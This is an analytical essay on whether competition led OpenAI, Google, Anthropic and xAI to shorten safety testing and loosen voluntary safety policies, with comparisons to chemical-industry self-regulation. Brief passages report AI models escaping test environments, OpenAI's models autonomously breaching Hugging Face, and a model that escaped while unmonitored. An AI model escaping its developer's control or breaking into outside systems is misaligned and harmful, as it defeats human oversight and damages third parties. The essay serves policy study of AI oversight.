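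Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" (*Openai musk v altman mira murati*, 2026). In the testimony these articles report, she did not blame a competitor. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with its members (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

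If both accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders were willing to bypass the people who were supposed to oversee them in 2022 and 2023, when the company was well ahead in chatbots. Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India dates from the same period. Fear of losing the lead to Google cannot fully explain a habit that OpenAI already had. But OpenAI spent much longer testing GPT-4 than it later spent on GPT-4o, so its earlier record is mixed.

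The trial did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jury never considered the allegations themselves and that Musk announced an appeal.

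During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. OpenAI is therefore willing to say that a rival forced it to make a major change, at least when the change concerns raising money, but it denies that competition affects its safety testing.

### From six months to a few days

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled o1 and was much cheaper to use. Within days, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually direct admission that a competitor had changed OpenAI's timetable. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, at the end of the month. But it had announced the model in December and already planned to release it around the end of January, so the episode does not show that OpenAI cut testing because of DeepSeek.

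That April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers only days to test its models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report, quotes a current tester as saying that OpenAI should be more cautious at this stage, not less. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as bioweapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, by using automated tools and testing "near final" versions of its models.

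DeepSeek probably did not cause this decline, because most of it had happened by May 2024, before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. OpenAI was already testing quickly then, giving testers about a week for GPT-4o, although this is not strictly comparable with the six months for GPT-4. The week covered only tests for catastrophic risks, and the six months may have covered much more.

Automation may explain part of the change. A company can reuse automated tests built for one model on the next. If a new version differs only slightly from the last one, most of the earlier findings will still apply. A company that updates its models every month or two could not spend six months testing each one unless it tested several at once.

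But automation works best for dangers that someone has already thought of. A biologist testing whether a model can help with an unfamiliar step in making a weapon has to try one approach, study the answers and then try another. Testing a nearly final version can also miss problems, because later training can change how the model behaves. The researchers who spoke of weaker bioweapons testing were complaining about its quality, and a faster method would not justify lower quality.

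OpenAI might release updates often because customers like them, but it also has to keep up with rivals that do the same. If rivals lead a company to choose a pace that leaves a week to test each model, competition has shortened the tests even if no manager cancels any.

### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3, its strongest model at the time, in November 2025. On 1 December Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red", the term Google had used three years earlier, and that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Citing The Information, Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman moved people and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week. In a memo the week before the "code red", he had warned of "rough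 vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds".

The threat to OpenAI was more serious than in May 2024. Google's chatbot had reached 650 million monthly users in October, compared with 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google could put its models into products that billions of people already used. OpenAI was losing money and counting on raising another $100 billion. The memos are also better evidence of how threatened OpenAI felt than anything known about GPT-4o, because Altman wrote them to his staff at the time.

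OpenAI released the promised model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Press reports said OpenAI had brought the launch forward. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, denied that the code red was the reason for the date, though she said it had helped. OpenAI said it had worked on the model for many months and that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). If so, OpenAI had a working version before Altman declared the code red, though not necessarily before Google released Gemini 3.

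Simo also said that GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on almost every measure of safety, including how it responded to users who mentioned self-harm or became emotionally dependent on it. Neither Goldman nor Kahn reports that OpenAI dropped a test, review or safeguard. The documented sacrifices were commercial, since the company postponed projects that might have earned money.

On this evidence, OpenAI was badly worried during the code red but did not visibly cut a safety step. This counts against the idea that greater fear leads to greater cuts, because the clearest reports of lost testing time at OpenAI concern a launch when it had much less to fear.

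But it is not strong evidence. Simo was promoting the product, and a model can score better on safety tests even if the company had less time to look for new problems. The selected customers, who included a note-taking company and an online shopping company, were judging how well the model did their work, not whether it was dangerous. A system card would not settle the question by itself either, because it lists the tests a company ran, and readers would need to know what the company had planned to notice that a test was missing.

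OpenAI may also have learned from GPT-4o. A member of its preparedness team had said in 2024 that it was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", and a company that prepares for quick launches can make them with less strain. Or short tests may have become normal. Staff who have only ever had a week to test a model are less likely to protest than those who remember having six months, because they may not notice that anything is missing. Many of the researchers most likely to object had already left.

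If we judge a company by its own standards, it can lower them, meet the lower standard, and not count as cutting further corners, however far its standards have fallen since it began. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its safety policy to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

### Outside testers in July 2026

By the summer of 2026, complaints about short testing times had spread beyond OpenAI. Some outside specialists who examine models before release said they now had far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They were describing the leading American developers in general, and Axios did not say which companies gave them the least time.

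Automation makes the shorter testing periods harder to justify than it might seem, because testers face other difficulties. They often have to share a single connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. If the limit were 20,000 questions a day, a tester could ask 100,000 questions in five days or 560,000 in four weeks, and better software could not raise either number. Larger tests also need more computing power than some testers have.

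Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, gave a reason for the short testing periods that does not depend on fear. Companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side", and one who insists on another month may not be invited back. Competition gives a company a reason to offer only a few days, but the company can do so because testers have no right to more time.

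A longer wait before release would not prevent every accident either. That July, OpenAI's models broke out of a safety test and, acting on their own, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. OpenAI then paused training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, and some evaluators now want outside testing to begin during training. That would give testers more time without delaying the launch, but a company would have to show outsiders its new models months before its rivals could see them.

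## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Google and OpenAI deny that competition weakened their safety reviews, but Anthropic publicly gave competition as a reason for weakening one of its rules. In September 2023 it promised not to train or release dangerous models until its safeguards were good enough. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may leave AI development to less careful rivals.

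### What Anthropic promised

The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic restated it in a later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause.

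The policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic named dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model had one of them, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. If it could not yet provide those safeguards, it had to wait, whatever its rivals were doing. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such capable models would require.

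The promise had some effect. To comply with ASL-3, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic had strong competitors at the time, so competition did not stop it from adding manageable safeguards.

Anthropic also loosened some of its requirements along the way, as the policy's changelog shows.

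| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | It could let improvements to a model accumulate for six months between full assessments, instead of three | Frequent assessments left too little time for thorough ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | It no longer had to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped in levels |
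| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do so, and the main dangers did not depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer had to pause regardless of what rivals did | A lone pause could make the world less safe |

Each of the earlier changes has a plausible technical reason, and Anthropic did not mention competitors when explaining them. But it made both of the 2025 changes within about two months of first having to apply ASL-3. A company that relaxes a requirement just before it takes effect may be acting on what it learned while preparing, or may simply find the change convenient.

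### What version 3.0 kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system be able to make a strong argument that the possibility of theft, even by a powerful state, does not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour. It could do all of this and still fall short of the safety it thinks the industry needs.

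Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept an official in charge of the policy and a way for employees to report violations anonymously.

The main additions are a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals, and Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but they can still prompt work. One was to build an internal system that could match all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. If it had missed the goal, the policy would not have required it to delay a model.

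Version 3.0 also makes it harder to use competition as an unstated excuse. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and how this affected its judgment. Records like these would have been useful in the Google and OpenAI cases.

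### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three situations. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could greatly speed up AI research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
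| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix does not require a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The 2023 promise covered that situation, which is where keeping it would have hurt Anthropic the most.

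Even where the appendix requires a delay, the requirement depends on facts that are hard to establish. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models and is 90% sure that each has contained the risk. If these judgments are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four have. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. If Anthropic delays while it is ahead, the delay cannot outlast its lead, so a three-month lead would allow a delay of less than three months. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell which situation applies.

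The logic resembles the fear case in the two-firm example, where a firm tests fully only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Anthropic hopes that if companies publish convincing evidence of their own safety, their rivals can be that confident.

The table of commitments is unchanged in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. In April, version 3.1 had added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which the company called a clarification. The addition shows that the appendix is not meant as a complete list of reasons to stop, but Anthropic can keep a promise to consider pausing without actually pausing.

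Anthropic has changed its definition of "highly capable" more substantially. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 requires either that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If AI systems would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means they improve 81-fold in that year. Anthropic also specified in July that the doubling does not count if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

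In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing of 10 November, in which the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The company was still "evaluating the implications". Since the threshold is meant to define a highly capable model, Anthropic may soon meet the appendix's condition about its own capabilities, if it has not already, but whether it must then delay will depend on its rivals.

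### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for dropping the promise is that its rivals would keep training while it paused. If it stopped for a year because it could not yet protect its next model from a foreign state's hackers, for example, customers and researchers would move to those rivals, and by the end of the year the most capable models would come from companies with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would have no frontier model for safety research and less influence with governments. In the policy's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Polborn's race model gives a similar result.

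This is fear in the race models' sense, and Anthropic stated it more clearly than any executive at Uber, Google or OpenAI did. But it wrote in the same passage that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was responding to what it thought rivals might do, and accused no particular company of having done it.

Anthropic's own models still carry risk when a rival is reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies' models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.75%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 5%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it almost doubles the other company's risk, to more than 9.75%. (This reasoning doesn't apply in Polborn's model, which assumes that the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone.) Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much its presence at the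 frontier makes its rivals safer, which nobody has measured.

Amodei complicates this argument in a footnote, where he writes that a responsible company can raise its rivals' standards to some extent even when it is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic would lose some of its influence by falling behind during a pause, but not all of it. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from these admissions that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate".

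Any developer that considers itself more careful than average can make the same argument. If they all accept it, none of them will pause, and each can cite the others as its reason.

### Other reasons for the change

Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting the policy besides the danger of pausing alone. One was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

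The threshold for automated research has proved just as hard to apply. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

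When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it complained that ambiguous results had failed to persuade governments and other companies to act. Measurement problems are real, but they do not explain the withdrawal, because Anthropic had already been applying the stricter safeguards when in doubt.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic may be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models on its own. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". But the 2023 promise already required Anthropic to wait if safeguards were not ready. If Anthropic now finds waiting unacceptable, it must have another reason, such as the revenue it would lose or the rivals who would carry on without it.

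Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Strict rules for every developer would have made its promise much easier to keep, because its rivals would have had to pause too. Two of the other reasons therefore matter mainly because of competition. But a pause would cost Anthropic sales even if no rival overtook it, so the temptation to keep those sales may also have played a part.

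### Whether the promise was ever a constraint

Critics hold the timing against Anthropic more than any of its reasons. They argue that a promise to stop matters only when a company would rather continue, so a promise the company can withdraw at that point never constrained it. In their view, rivals and governments would have been foolish to rely on the pledge.

The personal post *responsible scaling policy v3*, an insider's defence published on the day of the change, concedes part of this. It predicts that some people will be upset that Anthropic is no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. It also points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word,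 but it also means that the promise was always weaker than it looked.

Still, the promise did constrain Anthropic somewhat, because the company built safeguards to comply with it. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the promise before complying became expensive.

Anthropic described this as acting openly before it reached the higher levels, but its models were already becoming more dangerous. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later wrote that the company first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026. Version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's strictest promise, took effect on the 24th of that month. The two events may be unrelated, since a rewrite of this size probably took a long time to prepare.

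### What Anthropic did with Claude and Mythos

Anthropic's decisions about particular models look more cautious than its changes to the policy. It has held models back at least three times, the first time before the policy existed.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used Claude for safety research and did not offer it to the public until the gap between Claude and the models already available had narrowed. In 2022 Anthropic had no chatbot business to lose and did not yet face a popular rival product. By waiting, it may have lost the chance to create the market that ChatGPT went on to dominate, though nobody can know how many users an early Claude would have attracted.

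Anthropic had more to lose by delaying Mythos, because by 2026 it had a large business and close competitors. In April it limited its strongest Mythos model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. In June, once it had stronger safeguards, it released Mythos-class models generally, about four months after it first had them. Amodei wrote that the wait "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

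Anthropic was therefore ahead when it held back Mythos, and it had been ahead of the publicly available models when it held back Claude. A company with a lead can use part of it for safety work and still finish first. Both delays resemble the promise in Appendix A to wait while Anthropic leads, although the first came long before the appendix. The delays show that Anthropic will give up some commercial advantage, but not what it would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it. Some of the Mythos lead seems to have lasted, at least over Chinese developers. Constantin reports that Anthropic described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting security flaws in October, eight months after Anthropic first had such models.

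### The delays of November 2026

The delays Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 are better evidence of restraint under competition. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. No security incident forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

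Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing. The 2023 promise would have called for delays like these, but Anthropic now chose whether to start or end them.

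Anthropic was probably more worried than before. Johnson notes that models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped from internal test environments over the summer, and Anthropic had just announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic may also have been under less financial pressure than OpenAI was when it released o1 during a fundraising round, since Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

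People disagree about how far the training delay will set Anthropic back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei may still be right that six weeks matters commercially, since the estimate doesn't cover sales. But if the research hardly slows, Anthropic may recover much of the lost time.

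Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's new measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones. He estimates that continuing the wait as AI increasingly automated its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Its reassignment of staff may be a harder sacrifice to reverse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

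Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which benefits from looking careful. Even so, Anthropic postponed its next models in a tight race, which a company that sacrificed safety whenever rivals were close would not have done.

### A looser rule and a less safe model

Anthropic clearly cut a corner in its written policy. It had treated an unconditional promise to wait as necessary, then rewrote that promise, with competition as a stated reason. No one has shown that the rewrite led it to release a model that the old policy would have stopped. Anthropic held back Mythos under the new policy, and did so for longer than its later six-week postponement of training.

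The closest candidate is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Its system card is dated the day before the filing about the threshold. In the card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner). Version 2.0 of the policy required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, so an uncertain judgment might not have been enough.

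The comparison is imperfect, because the older versions defined the threshold differently and Anthropic might have found another way to comply. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but that was before Mythos 5.2. The old promise might not have affected Mythos 5.2. It would matter more for the models Anthropic plans to start training in January, because the company expects AI to speed up its research dramatically and does not yet have the level of security it recommends for the whole industry.

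## Voluntary safety commitments under competition

When Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, it made some of its duties depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI had added a similar clause to its own safety policy ten months earlier, and Google's policy also takes other developers' actions into account. Companies have made other promises directly to governments, without such clauses, and researchers have checked how many they kept.

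### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

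In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
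4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the full text of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promises to share information supporting the fourth claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

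The first condition commits OpenAI to using the clause only after a rival has acted, not merely because it fears that one will. The firms in the repeated version of the worked example about testing AI systems also wait for a rival to act.

The fourth condition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI only has to do better than its careless rival. If OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 40%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 41% and still meet the condition. The third condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI could argue that anyone it refuses would go to the rival.

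That argument works better for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will provide them, so a second adds little danger. But a second company's model that might escape its developer's control adds another chance of an accident. OpenAI's clause covers both misuse and accidents.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, still welcomes the clause. It doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but considers a promise to announce the change better than nothing, and suggests that the promise may make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Its larger complaint is that "sufficiently minimize" is so vague that the framework hardly constrains OpenAI even without the clause.

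In the same rewrite, OpenAI loosened other requirements unrelated to rivals. It had promised in the earlier framework that independent outsiders would audit its test results, but according to the post, it ignored that promise. The new framework provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, less than a year after the dispute over whether GPT-4o had exceeded its persuasion threshold. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society.

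### Has OpenAI used the clause?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause, but it can take rivals into account without one. In an ordinary review, its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could therefore judge OpenAI's planned safeguards sufficient partly because a rival had released a model carelessly, and OpenAI would not have to tell the public.

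The clause was apparently still in force in September 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

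OpenAI made the new rewrite because of its own problems, namely Astra's abilities and the model that broke into Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI tightened its safeguards. Constantin reports that it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), put its largest training run on hold and made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

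OpenAI took these measures despite competition, although it did so after an embarrassing accident. Uber similarly returned to two operators per car after the crash in Tempe. It is still unknown what OpenAI would do if a rival released a dangerous model first.

### Google's version

Google also takes its rivals' behaviour into account, but in a different way. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them.

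| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| When a rival's conduct matters | After a confirmed release or development of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | As one factor in ordinary decisions |
| Announcement | A condition of using the clause | Not a condition of making the comparison |
| Standard the company must keep | More protective than the careless rival | For security, matching similar models may be enough |
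| Risks covered | All three categories in the framework | For safeguards on released models, misuse only; for security, misuse and automated AI research |

Google's distinction between misuse and other risks makes sense because, if a dangerous model is already public, another adds less to the risk of misuse than to the risk of accidents. But Google can make this comparison as part of an ordinary decision, so outsiders may never learn that a rival's release affected the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, describes the latest version as an improvement but notes that it leaves unclear who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

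In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This shows that Google will sometimes give up a full release. But OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra the month before, so it isn't clear that Google was holding back while a careless rival went ahead.

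### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test models before release, protect their weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 on a rubric, using public evidence of what they had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

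These scores measure what companies disclosed as well as what they did, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score badly. The White House also created no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments, which were often too vague for anyone to tell what keeping them would require. The study therefore concludes that much of what companies did remains highly uncertain.

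Twenty companies made more specific promises around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework. These included all three Chinese signatories and five companies from other countries.

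Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve existing frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. The criteria drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

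The most important promise, to stop if the risk is too high, has hardly been tested in public. A company that sets its own risk threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it can keep the promise without ever stopping.

### Two late model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it would provide the documentation when the model became generally available. The public could already use the model, however. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

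Google may have finished testing the model before releasing it, even though it published the card late. But outsiders could not check the results while people were already using the model. Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023. In both cases it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, but no public record shows that anyone at Google delayed the Gemini card because of a rival.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a worse record. It signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promising a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its deadline. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a system card. It published the card and the finished framework in August, about six weeks after the release. xAI was a newcomer with a strong reason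 to hurry, but it never said that competition caused the delay, and Musk's companies have a habit of missing their own deadlines on other matters too.

### Did companies that were behind comply less?

If fear of being overtaken makes companies break promises, we would expect companies that are behind to keep fewer. At first sight, the White House scores fit this. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of those six taking the top six places out of 16 would be about one in 8,000.

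But forum membership is a poor measure of who is ahead. Meta and Amazon were not leading the race in 2025, yet they scored better than all ten non-members. The members are mostly large companies with staff to write reports, and they may have joined because they already cared about such commitments. Apple came last, but it signed a year after the first companies and had barely entered the race, so its low score more likely reflects a lack of involvement than panic.

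The late model cards are also inconclusive. xAI was behind and complied poorly, but Google published a card late for a model that put it at or near the top of public rankings. A proper test would record each company's position before every release and then check which promises it kept. There are too few frontier developers and clear breaches to show whether companies that are behind comply less.

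### What happened in the chemical industry

Much better data are available for an older industry, chemical manufacturing. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on pollution and safety. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

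Andrew King, who later helped test Christensen's 77 cases, studied the programme with Michael Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. US law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

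The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than those that did not, and after joining they reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

Later research supports part of this finding and qualifies the rest. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted more carefully for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership made industrial accidents much less likely.

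One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary programme may spread good methods that help companies do what is already in their interest, but fail where safety costs them more than it saves. If AI is similar, voluntary commitments should be better at preventing a model from deleting customers' files than at preventing it from helping a stranger build a weapon.

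Responsible Care mainly shows how companies can be tempted to neglect a voluntary commitment. Its members gained from neglecting the codes whether or not other members did the same, and they weren't racing to launch a new technology. The comparison also shows why consistent measurement matters, since King and Lenox could detect the members' failure only because the law required every plant, inside the programme or out, to report its emissions in the same way.

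### Laws that bind companies to their own policies

Some AI safety commitments are no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

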